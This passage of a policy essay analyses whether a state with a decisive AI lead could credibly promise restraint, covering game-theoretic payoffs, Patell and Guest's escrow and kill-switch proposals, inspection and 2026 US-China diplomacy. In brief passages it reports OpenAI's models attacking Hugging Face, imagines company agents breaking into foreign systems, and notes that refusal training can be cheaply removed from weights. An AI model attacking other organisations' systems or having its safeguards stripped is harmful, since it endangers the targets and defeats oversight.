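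These results are suggestive, but games are better at showing how a war could start than how likely it is. The higher risk of invasion in the Paris session was the moderator's judgement, so it reflected the assumptions behind the game. RAND's participants advised only Washington, which faced a Chinese programme, so their choices are better evidence of how Americans might respond to a Chinese lead than of how Beijing would respond to an American one.

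## Could a state with a decisive AI lead credibly restrain itself?

A rival would have less reason to attack a country's AI project if it trusted that country to behave well after succeeding. But a larger lead makes that trust both more important, because the country could do more harm, and harder to earn, because others could do less to punish it for breaking a promise. The commitment problem is therefore most severe when one country has a decisive lead.

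### When restraint stops paying

In Ikenberry's bargain, a leading state accepts limits because coercing others takes a lot of resources and its lead will fade. AI might remove both reasons. In the earlier two-period example, each round of coercion reduced the leader's payoff by 20, and the amount it could take fell from 80 to 50 as it weakened. Suppose that AI does the watching and punishing, which cuts that reduction to 2, and that the leader no longer expects to decline.

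| | First period | Second period | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, as before | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 90 |
| Coercion, no decline | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 120 |
| Coercion, cheap enforcement | 80 − 2 = 78 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 126 |
| Coercion, both changes | 80 − 2 = 78 | 80 − 2 = 78 | 156 |
| Agreed rules | 60 − 5 = 55 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 110 |

Either change alone makes coercion the better choice, and both together give it an advantage of 46. AI might also reduce the resources needed to maintain the rules, but even if they required none, the leader would keep only 120. The leader therefore no longer has the self-interested motive for restraint that the institutional account relies on.

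The assumptions may be wrong, though. Coercion could stay difficult, because a nuclear-armed state can still threaten the leader's cities and its targets will have AI too. If coercion used up more than 25 a round, the leader would still do better under the rules. The lead could also fade, but if coercion were easy, the amount the leader could take in the second period would have to fall from 80 to below 34 for the rules to be better.

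The leader may also care how large the total is. The example divides a fixed 100, but willing partners might produce more than frightened ones. If cooperation made the total 40 percent bigger, the leader's 60 percent would be worth 84 in each period, or 79 after costs, slightly more than coercion brings. Such a gain is harder to imagine if AI could replace the foreign scientists and factories that the leader once needed.

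The example also leaves out the risk that rivals who expect coercion will attack before the lead is decisive. Even a 25 percent chance of an attack that left the leader 200 worse off would cancel the advantage of coercion. A country on its way to a decisive lead therefore has a strong selfish reason to promise restraint. But its rivals can foresee that once it is safely ahead, the danger will have passed and it will gain 23 in every period by breaking the promise.

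### Putting a price on a broken promise

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways around this. They define restraint as the United States not threatening its adversaries' survival, which they call "trampling", even if it had AI that made doing so easy. This standard is much less demanding than Ikenberry's. A restrained America could still keep its lead, outcompete everyone and give other countries no say in how it used its AI. They aren't sure that AI could make any country so dominant, but they think the fear of it might be enough to start a war.

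They see two main obstacles to credible restraint. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions also change. Voters may replace a well-meaning government, or it may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach.

Research on international relations describes four ways a state can back a promise with costs. They differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later behaviour.

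| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Patell and Guest's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Poorly suited, since an aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | Same problem |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | Useful, but probably too weak alone |
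| Reducible | Now, with a refund for keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | Among the more promising, but the sum may have to be enormous |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of peaceful intent because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does. Suppose an attack would do 30 units of harm to either state, and the aggressive state also expects to gain 50 from dominating others later. The peaceful state would sacrifice up to 30 to prevent the attack, and the aggressive one up to 80. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the peaceful one.

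Tying hands and reducible costs mostly work by deterring aggression. In Patell and Guest's basic model, they deter a government if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from aggression, but they don't reveal whether it is aggressive. Damage to a government's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if they benefited from the breach. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

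A promise of restraint must also remain credible despite possible changes of government. In the model, a rival holds back only if the chance of being trampled is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate a 20 percent chance. (This assumes that its attack would certainly work. If the attack were less reliable, it would tolerate a higher chance.) If each presidential election carried a 10 percent risk of bringing an aggressive government to power, the chance would be 19 percent after two elections and 27 percent after three, so the rival could accept the promise for eight years but not for twelve.

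Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. The United States might build only AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities or that refused to use them against other countries. But nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. A system that helped with ordinary research could also invent weapons that people could use without the system, or help to build a successor without these limits. Fixing a system's values so firmly that every successor kept them would make mistakes harder to correct, and someone could use the same technique to lock in bad values.

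### From pledges to kill switches

The measures Washington could start soon are modest. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave. The Pentagon could stop using a waiver that limits what most of Congress learns about its most secret weapons projects, at least for weapons that AI helped design. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.

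Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but the law would have to be worded to cover attacks by machines. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack carried out by machines in an afternoon might meet neither condition. Congress didn't pass that bill or two later ones that Patell and Guest cite. Some of these steps could also backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might convince China that such weapons were about to appear.

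Patell and Guest don't think any of these measures would be enough alone, though several together might be. They also describe three more drastic ones:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.
- **Active shields.** Some weapons would work only in defence. A missile might disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which is fairly simple because it only has to know where it is. A weapon that had to judge who had started a war would be much easier to fool.
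- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike would trigger the loss of something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar feature, under which UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a false alarm, or an enemy's forgery, could cripple the country's defences.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today, and they are not at all sure that it should. They are more hopeful about modest measures because a rival probably won't be certain of the worst. A Chinese planner might see a 50 percent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that it would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Multiplying these gives a 24 percent chance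 that the state is destroyed, which is more than the 20 percent that the rival in the earlier example could tolerate. If American measures cut the 80 percent to 50, the overall risk would fall to 15 percent and the planner would advise waiting.

This is the best argument in the paper, but it weakens as the lead grows. If the planner became 95 percent sure both that a decisive lead was possible and that the Americans would get it, the chance that they would misuse it would have to be below about 22 percent. Modest measures would therefore do the most good early, before many people in Washington felt any need for them. They might need to last only until the rival caught up.

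### Restraint without a decisive lead

Mazarr largely avoids the problem because he doesn't expect any country to gain a decisive lead. Under his proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States would promise not to attack Chinese AI projects and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. It could also work with China against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

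Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He relies more on protection that would let each country survive an attack and retaliate. China would not need to trust American intentions much if it knew it could retaliate. That makes his proposal easier to carry out than Patell and Guest's, but it solves a different problem. If the United States became able to disarm China, China would have only American promises to rely on.

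In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more investment at home. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as a threat to American survival, because the United States has its nuclear deterrent. They think an AI gap between the two countries would matter only if it was big enough to endanger the American homeland. They would rely less on punitive trade controls and partly replace traditional alliances with looser partnerships among states, investment funds and companies.

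Lonergan and Jensen think such a policy would benefit the United States whether or not other countries trusted it, so those countries may find it easier to believe than a promise. But it would be easy to reverse. Lonergan and Jensen expect AI to let the armed forces replace people with drones, which would save money but also make it cheaper to intervene abroad again. Their policy might also reassure China but worry America's allies. They welcome Europe's wish for more independence, but Poland or Japan could see an American withdrawal as abandonment.

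### Sharing control, inspections and access

Escrow comes close to shared ownership, because another government would physically control part of what makes the leader strong. If the United States kept a third of its 72 percent share of the world's AI compute abroad and the hosts seized it, its share would fall to 48 percent and everyone else's would rise to 52 percent. That would be a real penalty if the hosts dared to impose it. But the United States could copy its best models home before breaking its word, or use its new weapons to take the chips back.

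Shares in an American AI company would give foreign governments much less control. The export order of June 2026 showed that Washington can override a company's agreements with customers abroad. Joint ownership would restrain the United States only if its foreign partners had some physical or technical means of stopping the models from running.

Inspection would require even more openness. A rival would need to know that the systems it had been shown were harmless, that nobody had altered them since, and that there were no others. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of compute throughout the country. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a possible system of international limits on AI that would combine inspection with concentrating hardware in known places, limiting the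 compute used for training and restricting research. It recommends that governments start by tracking chips and telling each other where their major data centres are.

A public list of data centres would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone planning an attack. It would therefore conflict with Mazarr's proposal, which includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that nobody could destroy it. Governments might be able to allow inspection and still prevent attacks by disclosing sites and protecting them heavily, but each would have to decide how much secrecy it could give up.

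Guaranteed access would be easier to arrange. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments, companies and charities would have to pay for the chips and replace them as they aged. Washington would find it harder to switch off chips in the Caribbean or Africa than a service running in Virginia. A basic supply wouldn't stop a dominant state from coercing anyone, but it would give poorer countries more reason to want AI to succeed.

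### What restraint could cost

Critics may object that restraint would hand the lead to a less scrupulous rival. Patell and Guest can answer that their proposals would limit how the United States uses its AI, not whether it builds it. They add that the aim is to help the United States by making war less likely, just as it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. This is a good answer for pledges and a stronger Congress, but a weaker one for keeping chips abroad and limiting what AI can do, since either could slow the United States down.

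The measures would also do nothing about a Chinese lead unless China adopted some of its own. Patell and Guest leave joint restraint for later research. It may be hard to arrange, because several of their ideas depend on an independent legislature and a public willing to criticise the government. China would need other ways to make its promises believable.

A later government could also undo most of what an earlier one had promised. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum in a day. Laws are harder to change, and chips on foreign soil would be harder still to recover, because a new president would have to persuade or force the host to return them. But governments are least likely to accept the arrangements that would best survive an election.

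Private companies hold much of the AI capability, so a government's promise of restraint may not cover the people who could do harm. Patell and Guest reply that the armed forces buy from these companies and may become more closely tied to them. Rivals also tend to assume the ties are already close. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as a sign of American state power.

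A government's promise of restraint would mean little if it couldn't also control what its companies' AI systems did. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) gives the attack as one reason why Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered the attack.

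Companies can try to restrain the government too, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the Pentagon punished the company for it, so a rival would be unwise to rely on American companies to refuse the government's demands.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

The Chinese and US governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the first round had taken place by 24 September. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints, are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

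By Patell and Guest's standards, this is mostly cheap talk, because neither side would lose much by abandoning it. The incident channel is still useful, because Washington could use it to quickly explain what had happened if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese system.

Ten days before the summit, Trump had dismissed calls for new controls, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This is close to the opposite of a credible commitment, because other countries would have to rely on the judgement of one person whose term ends in January 2029.

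Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that both leaders wanted a person involved in any major military operation. Such a rule could help prevent an accidental war. It wouldn't reassure a country that feared a deliberate attack, because a person could still order one.

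Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Patell and Guest's definition allows a country to extend its lead while promising restraint. But tighter controls make a decisive American lead more likely, so a Chinese planner would need stronger assurances about how Washington would use it.

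The Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, contains more detailed promises. The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists neither the American nor the Chinese government as a signatory. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked teeth. Still, these are public, written promises, and customers and regulators can hold the companies to them. But the promises concern the safety of the models, not what a government may do with them.

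António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further on 23 November, when he asked countries at the Barbados summit to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that makers of AI should be as accountable as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants to build on a UN dialogue in which every country has a voice. That approach is closer to Ikenberry's idea of restraint than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed.

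His framework would need American support, because most of the leading companies are American. Trump seems unlikely to give it. Days before the appeal, he warned against robust regulations that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). In September he preferred an agreement with technology executives that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

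Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written promise not to strike first with AI-designed weapons would be a small advance, because a country that broke it would at least damage its reputation. An exchange of information about large data centres would be a bigger advance, because each government would reveal something it now keeps secret.
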